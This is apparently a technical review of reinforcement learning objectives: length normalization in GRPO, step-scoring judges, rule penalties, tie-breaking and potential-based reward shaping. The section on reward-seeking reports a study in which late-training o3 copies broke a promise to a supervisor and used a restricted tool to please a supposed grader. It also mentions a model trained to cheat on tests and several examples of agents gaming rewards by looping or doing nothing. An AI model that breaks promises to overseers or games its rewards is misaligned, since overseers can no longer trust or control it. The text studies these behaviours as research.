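### How much the length effect matters

Researchers have since agreed on the arithmetic but not on how much it matters. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that dividing by length favours short answers when most answers are correct and long ones when most are wrong. They consider the effect "not very significant" in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update.

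The effect was much stronger in GSPO, a related method that also averages over each answer's tokens. GRPO and GSPO both use clipping, which ignores updates that would change a probability too much. In GSPO, clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. When only the learning rule differed, the same model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

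Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length cancels the division by length. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 11,014 tokens per answer and scored 83.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 6,757 tokens and 76.7% under GSPO. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to another model's training data, its answers grew longer even under GSPO.

Outside mathematics, a preference for short answers can make a model leave things out. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, the answers with above-average rewards tended to be short, so dividing by length pushed it towards reporting fewer objects.

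The starting model also makes a difference. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) applied GRPO's division by length to two small models. The first had already learned from a reasoning model's answers, and it trained stably. The second had only general pretraining. Its training was unstable, and its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. Token weights become more unequal as answer lengths vary more, and early in training the lengths of the second model's answers to a single question varied by 110% of their mean, compared with 45% for the first.

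*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) presents a method that penalizes long wrong answers more heavily. The method shortened wrong answers by only 1% to 3%, from 748 to 739 tokens in one test and from 781 to 759 in another.

Removing the division by length does not necessarily keep answers short. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a method with equal weight for all tokens consistently produced longer answers than GRPO, but not necessarily more accurate ones. Nohara and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with equal token weights. Its answers on AIME 2024 averaged over 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% were correct. Adding a suitable length penalty reduced the average to about 6,600 tokens and raised accuracy to 24.7%.

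*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) argues that neither weighting tokens equally nor dividing by answer length is neutral. Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 100 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,000. With equal weight per token, the wrong answers have ten times as much total weight as the correct ones. Dividing by length makes the totals equal but gives each token in a long answer less weight. Still, only equal token weights with a constant divisor produce updates that follow the gradient of expected reward on average. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), individual updates vary more under this method.

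### Adding or averaging scores for steps

An agent that carries out a task on a computer may take dozens of steps, and designers often want to score the steps as well as the result. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, built a judge for this purpose, a language model that reads the record of a run. It gives the whole run a score S and puts each step into one of nine classes with fixed scores. Completing part of the task earns 0.15, for example, a good choice between visible options earns 0.10, a detour costs 0.05 and a harmful action costs 0.15. Routine steps on the right path score 0. The reward for a run of N steps with scores s₁ to s_N is

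R = S + (2/N)(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N).

Dividing by N prevents the agent from earning more just by taking more steps. Suppose a direct run has two steps that each complete part of the task and three routine steps. A second run takes the same steps but adds five loops, each with a detour (−0.05) and a good choice that leads back (0.10).

| Run | Steps | Step term if scores are added | Step term if scores are averaged |
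|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| With five loops | 15 | 1.10 | 0.07 |

The scores in each loop have a positive sum, so adding them up rewards the agent for repeating the loop, just as a positive step reward encourages pacing in the corridor. With averaging, the loops lower the reward.

Averaging still leaves an incentive to take more steps. A run with one harmful action and two routine steps averages −0.05 per step, and twelve more routine steps would improve the average to −0.01. A failed run is therefore penalized less if it is long, as a wrong answer is under GRPO. The judge's score for the whole run takes unnecessary steps into account, which should reduce this incentive.

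After computing R, Wan and colleagues use GRPO to give every step in a run the same advantage. A harmful click in an otherwise good run therefore gets positive credit. Adding the step scores to the judge's overall score still seemed to help. In a test with presentation software, it raised success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%, though this was a single comparison and repeated runs typically differed by about 2 points.

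Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step extra credit based on its own score. Across two models and three kinds of task, the change in success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. More detailed credit is evidently not enough to improve learning, perhaps because the judge is often wrong about single steps. In runs labelled by people, it found only a third of the faulty steps.

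### Penalties and doing nothing

Some rules matter to a designer even when breaking them doesn't affect the result. An agent that phones companies to resolve its user's disputes should not call outside business hours, but a reward for resolving a dispute doesn't depend on the time of the call. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) proposes a second source of credit for such rules. A program checks each action and attaches a penalty of −λ to the tokens of a forbidden action and a credit of +β to the tokens of an action that fulfils a requirement. The reward for the outcome still applies to the whole run.

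The additional signal also helps when all runs in a group fail. Their rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from them. If only some of the runs broke a rule, the penalty still distinguishes them from the rest.

Li and Shi tested penalties for destructive commands, such as those that delete files, on a 4-billion-parameter command-line agent. Over five training runs, the penalized agent averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for an agent rewarded only for the outcome. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't avoid violations simply by doing less. Both agents succeeded on only about a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalties would restrain a more capable agent.

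Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They penalized each step that produced an error, without rewarding the outcome. With this penalty alone, success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. The model could avoid every penalty by not attempting a proof. When the researchers added credits for progress, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached a perfect success rate.

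Even an outcome reward may not prevent an agent from learning to do nothing. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and it typically involves k errors, each with a penalty of λ. If the agent receives the plain sum, the expected reward is p − λk for trying and 0 for doing nothing. With λ = 0.1 and three errors per attempt, trying is better only if p is above 0.3, and a model at the start of training may be far below that. Li and Shi scale the two signals separately before combining them, partly so that neither overwhelms the other.

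They give four rules for penalties:

- Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that the agent should take instead.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the right action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it cannot earn the credit by a trick.

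The credits can create their own length problem. In a software-repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received credit for running tests and editing code. By the end of training, it ran about 8 tests per task in one training run and 13 in another, but fixed essentially no bugs in either. Li and Shi regard the change as better working habits, and the penalized actions did become rarer. But a credit for each test also rewards more testing, whether or not it helps. On another task, they found that runs became bloated unless they phased out the credits once the agent followed the rules.

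### How far the comparison with robots goes

The same arithmetic determines how an objective affects length and inaction in language models and robots. The proof-writing model stopped attempting proofs, much as the swimming particle used no thrust when its reward depended only on energy. Unlike a step reward, GRPO's division by length is part of the learning rule, so a designer who looked only at the reward function would not find it.

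The comparison is less useful for predicting what a model will do at the start of training. A robot's controller usually begins with nearly random movements, while a language model begins with strong habits from the text it has read. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and rechecked its work before reinforcement learning, so rewards did not have to create this behaviour. They also trained two versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the same method. Average scores on five mathematics tests rose from 3.3 to 6.8 for the original version and from 6.0 to 14.8 for a version with extra pretraining on mathematical text.

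Clipping can reinforce a model's existing habits. With a typical limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Existing habits may help explain why some models have improved after training on random rewards (discussed in a later section).

Habits can also keep a model from finding the right action. In one of Li and Shi's tasks, the model had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. The model never read the access file, even when its instructions contained the rule, so it never got credit for doing so. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration, the model learned to solve the task every time, including on new examples.

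## When several paths earn the same return, what picks one?

The learning method has its own biases, apart from any the model had before training, and these can determine which path the agent takes when several are equally good. Rewards that value actions equally make such ties common, as with the zigzag and straight paths when every move carries the same penalty.

### Seventy shortest paths

An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is in the top right corner, four cells to the right and four up. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal ends the episode. A shortest path has four moves right and four moves up, in any order, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 shortest paths. They all have the same return under any discount factor. Until the agent reaches the top row or the right-hand column, moving right and moving up are both optimal.

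When several actions tie for the highest value, many programs take the one listed first. If "right" comes before "up", the agent goes right four times and then up four times, in an L shape. Another agent might choose one of the 70 paths at random, with equal probability. Six routes lead to the centre cell and six lead on from it, so 36 of the 70 paths pass through it. A third agent might toss a coin whenever the two moves tie. It reaches the centre if exactly two of its first four moves go right, which happens in 6 of 16 cases.

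| How the agent breaks ties | Runs through the centre | Runs along one of the two L-shaped paths |
|---|---|---|
| First-listed best move | 0% | 100% |
| Random choice among paths | 51% | 3% |
| Coin toss at each cell | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The two random agents differ because more paths lead onward from central cells. After one move right, 20 of the 35 remaining paths go up next, so the agent that chooses among paths goes up 57% of the time, while the agent that chooses evenly between moves goes up 50% of the time. An entropy bonus can produce either kind of randomness. With no discounting and a temperature α close to zero, an agent that counts future entropy, as SAC does, chooses evenly among the paths. An agent that counts only the entropy of its current choice, like SACLite, chooses evenly between moves.

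The reward and the environment are the same in all three rows. A slightly higher reward for one path would change every row, so the reward causes the tie. But reversing the order of the action list flips the L-shaped path even though the reward stays the same. Exact planning, which a later section uses as a control, also has to break the tie. Knowing the best policies under this reward only narrows the agent's path to 70 candidates.

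### Near-ties and the random seed

A learner estimates values from samples, so when two actions have close enough values, sampling error can decide between them as if they were tied. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a 5 × 5 grid with the same 70 paths. Each move worked about half the time and otherwise ended the episode in failure. In every cell, one of the two moves was slightly more likely to work. The learner estimated these probabilities from samples and took the move with the highest estimated value. Over 500 runs with fresh samples, it produced 465 different policies and 64 different paths. The most common path appeared in 9.2% of runs.

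They also tested a chain of eight decisions, each between an action that worked 52% of the time and one that worked 48%. The learner sampled each action 40 times, which is few enough that the worse action looks better about a third of the time. The learner produced 168 of the 256 possible policies.

Their remedy is to take the first-listed action whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the best. In the grid, a tolerance of 0.02 reduced the 465 policies to 56 and the 64 paths to 5, and one path appeared in 89% of runs. But eight moves that each work half the time all succeed only about once in 256 attempts, so the starting cell's value is about 0.004. Near the start, the tolerance is larger than any action's value, so the rule picks "right" whatever the estimates are. The dominant path is therefore probably the L, and the runs gave similar results mostly because they used the same action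 list.

### Initial policies, exploration and networks

The policy an agent starts with can also break ties. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) analyses an idealized policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly in infinitely small steps. If several policies are optimal, the method converges to the one closest to the initial policy, by a certain measure of distance, so an agent that favors going right at first will still favor it at the end. If the agent starts with a uniform policy, it ends with the highest-entropy optimal policy, even with no entropy bonus in the objective. Under simplifying assumptions, *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds a similar tendency in methods that learn values and a policy together.

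Exploration rules can divide their choices differently between equally good actions. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out equally often. One standard rule, UCB, picks the machine with the higher optimistic estimate of its payout rate. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payout rate for each machine and picks the machine with the higher draw. *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2021) gave the first analysis of how UCB behaves in this situation. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that UCB approaches an even split, while under Thompson sampling the split in a single run can be arbitrarily lopsided. Such a run can look like a strong preference for one machine, even though both pay equally often.

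Neural networks add patterns when they generalize from familiar states to new ones. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained agents on small grids and tested them with the goal in new places. A Q-learning agent that always took the highest-valued move completed at most 9% of the new grids. It nearly always got stuck in a loop, such as going up from one cell and back down from the next. This resembles the pacing of an agent with a positive step reward, but here only the goal gave a reward.

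Charniak also measured how REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, divided its choices between equally good moves. On a scale where 1 means that one move gets all the probability, the imbalance ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, although the network treated rotated and mirrored grids alike. An entropy term lowered the imbalance to between 0.54 and 0.67, but the agents then took more unnecessary steps in four of the five settings.

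### Actions that drop out of use

Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022), in *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, traced this kind of imbalance to the learning rule. In their simplest experiment, an agent sees a handwritten digit, guesses which of the ten digits it is, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. A policy-gradient agent and a Q-learning agent with the same simple network learned the task in about the same time. But for most of its training, the policy-gradient agent never guessed 2, 7 or 8, while the Q-learning agent showed no such gap.

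Suppose all ten guesses have a probability of 0.1 and the policy-gradient agent correctly guesses "1". The update raises the score for "1" in proportion to 0.9 and lowers each of the other nine in proportion to 0.1. Because pixel values are never negative, the update can't move another image's scores in the opposite direction, so "7" becomes less likely even for pictures of a 7. A wrong guess earns 0 and changes nothing, so digits that earn rewards early come to dominate the guesses. Q-learning changes only the score of the digit it guessed, moving it towards the reward received, so wrongly guessing "1" lowers the score for "1".

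Dereventsov and colleagues found the same contrast between standard algorithms (A2C and PPO against DQN) on simulated tasks such as recommending one of 50 songs. They did not use an entropy bonus, which would probably have reduced the difference, and every task consisted of single decisions.

Each image has only one correct label, so the reward eventually brought the missing digits back. In the grid with 70 paths, right and up are both correct, so if the agent stopped using one of them, the reward would not bring it back.

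### A worse path with a higher estimate

A learning method can also override a real difference in return. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) compares two ten-step paths. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With γ = 0.95, the steady path has a discounted return of 16.05 and the peak path 12.81.

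The learner was a small network that used eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier states. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the credit reaches. After 1,000 episodes of ordinary gradient descent, the network valued the peak path more highly when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50. Veselý and colleagues explain that a large reward causes a large error, and correcting that error shifts weights that the network also uses for other states. The effect disappeared with RMSprop, a version of gradient descent that scales each update by the size of recent ones.

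The peak's early position may matter as much as its size. The training formula gives an error at step t a weight of λᵗ. With λ = 0.3, an error at the last step counts about 0.0002 times as much as one at the third, so the network has little chance to learn about late rewards, and most of the steady path's reward comes after the third step. A test with the peak near the end would help separate the effect of its position from that of its size. The study measured value estimates under random behaviour in one small environment. Still, an agent that acted on those estimates would take the worse path, which a designer who had worked out the best policy would not have expected.

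Even without ties, then, the best policy under a reward does not by itself predict the trajectory of a trained agent.

### Making separate runs agree

In Hussing and colleagues' work on consistent behaviour, three agents trained in the same way on the same simulated cheetah were all good at the task but began their runs differently. One started with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop and then a larger jump.

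The QED method trains two value networks in each run and raises the temperature α in states where the two disagree. A higher temperature pulls every run towards the same uniform policy, and α falls again as the estimates converge. The supporting theorem concerns two runs with different value estimates. If α is at least the largest difference between those estimates divided by κ, a constant that the designer chooses, the KL divergence between the two runs' policies is at most 2κ. A run has no access to another run's estimates, so QED uses the disagreement between the run's own two networks instead.

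Over 18 control tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100. For example, the simulated cheetahs trained with QED all began with a wide jump. With the more stable of two base algorithms, QED also cut the variance of returns by up to half. The strictest setting reduced that algorithm's performance by about 5% and the other's by more than 10%, and learning was slower.

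The task doesn't require the shared jump any more than it required the hop or the walk. Repeating an experiment with many seeds averages out random differences between runs, but it can't remove a bias that every run shares. Even if 89% of runs take the same path, the cause may be the order of a list rather than the task.

Agreement matters more when agents have to work together. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies teams whose members each see only part of the situation. Two teams that break a tie differently may be unable to swap members. With a strong enough entropy bonus, the teams stopped breaking ties arbitrarily and became fully compatible. But if the objective rewards future entropy and one outcome leads to an extra round with ten dummy actions, a larger bonus would push the teams more strongly toward that outcome, much as it draws an agent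 to the room with eight useless buttons.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Different goals can also earn the same return during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, not to look for the coin.

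Turner argued in 2022 that reward itself is one of these tied goals, and not the one a trained agent is likely to end up with. In a policy-gradient method, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to an action. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its computations when it does so are about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular motive to press it. Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin. Proofs that an algorithm finds the best policy typically assume that the agent tries every action, which an agent in the real world can't do.

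One objection is that Turner's argument was about methods that learn without a model of the environment, and so doesn't cover all of reinforcement learning. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. A program that plans ahead by comparing predicted rewards pursues reward fairly literally.

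A more damaging objection is that the paths seldom earn the same return throughout training. Few reward functions measure the task perfectly, and where they mismeasure it, an agent that aims at reward earns more than one that aims at the task. *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* argues that seeking reward is therefore always a successful strategy in training, but that the starting model and the training process determine whether it emerges. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a reward-seeker, a collection of context-dependent habits and an agent with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that training rewards.

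The starting model matters especially with language models. Turner's robot learns about rubbish before it could learn about reward. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so further training can reinforce reasoning about them from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce an agent that cares mainly about the reward signal.

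The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Højmark and colleagues took two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. In the test, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

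| Version of the model | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model largely did what it believed the grader would reward, even when its developer wanted something else. In related tests of coding style, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training, while the relative influence of other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, moved towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points before training that taught it to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

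These results count against any general claim that trained models ignore reward. They don't show that the late model values reward for its own sake, which Turner doubted, because Højmark and colleagues' measure also counts a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might follow its grader on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. With more training, the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one, and nobody could have worked out either figure from the reward function.

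## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Suppose a robot that drives in circles stops after a researcher doubles every reward. Doubling doesn't change how behaviours rank by total reward, so the cause must lie in how the robot learns. A researcher who tests for reward-induced bias by changing the reward therefore needs to know which changes should leave the best behaviour unchanged.

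### Scaling and constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number, so the ranking of trajectories and gambles stays the same. The multiplication has to cover every term, because doubling the reward for reaching a goal but not the penalty for acting makes the penalty half as large relative to the goal reward. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the ranking if all episodes have the same length or never end.

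Scaling the rewards can change the best behaviour when the agent also receives an entropy bonus. The best policy then depends on Q/α, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature α. In the earlier example with a narrow target and a wide one, an agent with α = 1 usually goes to the bad state, but doubling all the rewards makes it usually go to the good one.

Predictions about people's choices also depend on the scale of the reward. Under the usual model of how people compare two clips, 73% prefer the clip with the higher total reward when the totals differ by 1. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists the changes to a reward that affect each of the things researchers compute from it. A researcher who calls a change harmless therefore has to specify what it leaves unchanged.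 In this section, that is the set of policies that are best without an entropy bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards as hints, for example for getting closer to a goal. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method and proved that it preserves the best policies.

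The proof adds up the extra rewards along a trajectory from s₀ to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then lowers every return by Φ(s₀), so trajectories that start in the same state keep their order. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal, because the value of every policy falls by the same amount.

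If the designer does not know the environment's dynamics, no other kind of added reward has this guarantee. Even a small departure from the formula can matter. If a programmer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step compared with the correct formula. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 1 for each step it spends in a state with a potential of 100.

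### Bonuses that reward going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

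Suppose, as a simplified version of their bonus, that the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. The goal is 1,000 metres away, and there is no discounting. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer during one half of the loop and 40 metres further away during the other, so each loop earns about 40. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, so the agent can earn more by circling 26 times. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the agent loses as much by riding away as it gains by riding closer, and the loop earns nothing.

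Klassen gives a smaller example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1 and the agent can collect more reward by pacing back and forth than by finishing. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step back gives −4. The round trip then totals −2, as it did with the original reward.

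Designers can also prevent circling by changing which behaviour is best. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), all episodes have the same time limit, and the robot can earn more per step by standing still in the target zone than by driving. If driving earned 1 per step and standing 2, a robot that arrived at step t of a 1,000-step episode would earn 2,000 − t, while one that drove in circles throughout would earn 1,000. The robot therefore has a reason to arrive early. Discounting weakens this reason when the goal is far away, so the robot also gets an exploration reward to guide it over long distances.

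According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robots trained with reinforcement learning have used added rewards that lack potential-based shaping's guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged. Removing such a reward may therefore change the best policy as well as the speed of learning.

### Endings with different potentials

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and can change the best policy, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in a state with a potential of 0 can take one of two exits. The first earns nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the exit that earns nothing whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every value that practitioners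 use is above that.

An earlier remedy was to add no shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the problem back one step, because the leftover term then depends on the potential of the state just before the exit. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, so the two exits in the example are worth 0 and 100 again. The same rule covers time limits. If an episode runs out of time in an ordinary state, that state's potential is set to zero for that episode but can keep its usual value in others.

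Giving all endings the same potential C also works if there is no discounting, because every finished episode then gains C. With discounting, the gain is γᵀC, where T is the length of the episode. For C = 10 and γ = 0.99, the gain is about 9.0 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 100, so a positive C favours ending early and a negative C favours ending late.

With several agents, a wrong potential can create a new equilibrium, a situation in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. In a game from Grześ, the first player can choose a safe branch worth 9 or a branch where the players earn 10 if their next moves match and lose 10 if they don't. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first player would do better by choosing the safe branch. But it becomes an equilibrium if the game ends there and the mismatch has a large enough potential.

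### The same best policy can be harder to learn

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that an agent with potential-based shaping learns in the same way as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include the potentials. Good initial estimates can save an agent a lot of exploration, but an agent that starts with bad ones can be misled for a long time.

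Shaping may not help even when the potential of each state is its true value under the best policy. In a deterministic world, the shaped reward is then zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose value estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 overestimates every action and has to try them all. One that starts at −1 may keep repeating a poor action because it turns out better than estimated.

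Changing the initial estimates of a neural network is difficult, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potentials instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This adds b to the reward for each ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, an ordinary step gains 1 and the last step gains 100. The total discounted gain is 100 however long the episode lasts, because the larger bonus on the last step makes up for the bonuses the agent misses by stopping. The best policy therefore stays the same, whereas simply adding 1 to the reward for every step could change it.

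They tested the shift on two standard tasks, with ten training runs for each value of b:

- In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step until it fails or reaches 500 steps. The potential was higher when the pole was closer to vertical. With b at or below zero, agents learned faster and reached better policies than without shaping. With b above zero, their scores stayed close to zero.
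- In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 per step until the car reaches the top of the hill or 200 steps have passed. The potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 reliably produced agents that could reach the top, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

The difference probably comes from what ends an episode. A positive b makes the last step very attractive to an agent that has not yet learned the value of the other steps. In Cart Pole, the agent can reach the last step most quickly by letting the pole fall. In Mountain Car, an episode ends before the time limit only if the agent succeeds, and b = 1 also cancels the penalty of 1 for every ordinary step.

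The time limit itself caused problems on another grid, where each step gave a reward of −1. With the shift that theory recommended, some runs learned the shortest path very quickly and others did not learn it at all. The unsuccessful agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, because they had received the large final reward there. The best policy under the shaped reward still went to the goal, so this behaviour did not reflect a preference built into the objective.

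### Rewards that agree in only one environment

An agent can press button A or button B. Button A leads to a hallway, and the next step from there reaches a goal worth 5. Button B leads to an empty room, where the next step ends the episode with no reward. A designer gives the hallway a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent gains 10 on entering the hallway and loses 10 on leaving it.

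Suppose someone records the gain of 10 as a reward for pressing A instead of a reward for entering the hallway. The two descriptions give identical returns while A opens the hallway, but different returns once an electrician swaps the wires so that B opens it.

| Reward | A, original wiring | B, original wiring | A, wires swapped | B, wires swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for the goal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
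| With shaping for the room entered | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| With shaping for the button pressed | 5 | 0 | 10 | −5 |

After the swap, the agent presses A for the reward and ends up in the empty room. An equal loss no longer cancels the gain of 10, because the agent never enters the hallway.

This problem matters most when a program infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, since the program sees the expert in only one environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. They prove that a learned reward is disentangled from all dynamics if both it and the true reward depend only on the current state, it leads to the best policy in training, and the training environment connects its states well enough.

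The proof supposes that the two rewards differ by a shaping term. If both rewards depend only on the current state, the shaping term cannot vary with the next state, so all states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. If a chain of these equalities connects every pair of states, the potential is the same everywhere and the rewards differ only by a constant. This constant can still matter if the new environment lets the agent decide when an episode ends.

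Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, because shaping based on the room the agent actually enters also leaves the best behaviour unchanged when the wires are swapped.

They tested the idea by learning rewards in one environment and training new agents on those rewards in another. In a small maze, a wall forced the expert to go round on the left, and the researchers then moved the opening to the right. Only the agent trained on their method's state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged agents to follow the old path, which was now blocked.

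A second test used a simulated four-legged robot with two legs shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring an average of 130 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave a score of 316, so the learned reward was still far from perfect. With a policy copied from the undamaged robot, the disabled robot scored −59 and did not move forwards.

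A state-only reward can't penalise actions, though. When the environment did not change, restricting the reward to states cut the score on a simulated cheetah from 1,840 to 892. Fu and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the restriction is clearly unsuitable for a designer who cares how much effort the agent uses.

### Measuring how different two rewards are

Comparing two reward functions number by number can be misleading, because shaping may change every number without changing the best policy. Training an agent on each reward and comparing the results is slow, and the results also depend on the learning method. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a distance called EPIC that removes the harmless differences first. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) by

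R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The average over rewards from s′ subtracts γΦ(s′), and the average over rewards from s adds Φ(s) back. What remains is a difference between the average potentials of S and S′, which is zero if both come from the same distribution.

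EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation, so it does not change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by following the best policy for one when the other is correct, even if the dynamics change. They also found that the distance predicted how well training would work. But agents can still learn differently from rewards whose distance is zero, as they did in the successful and unsuccessful versions of Cart Pole above, which differ only by shaping.

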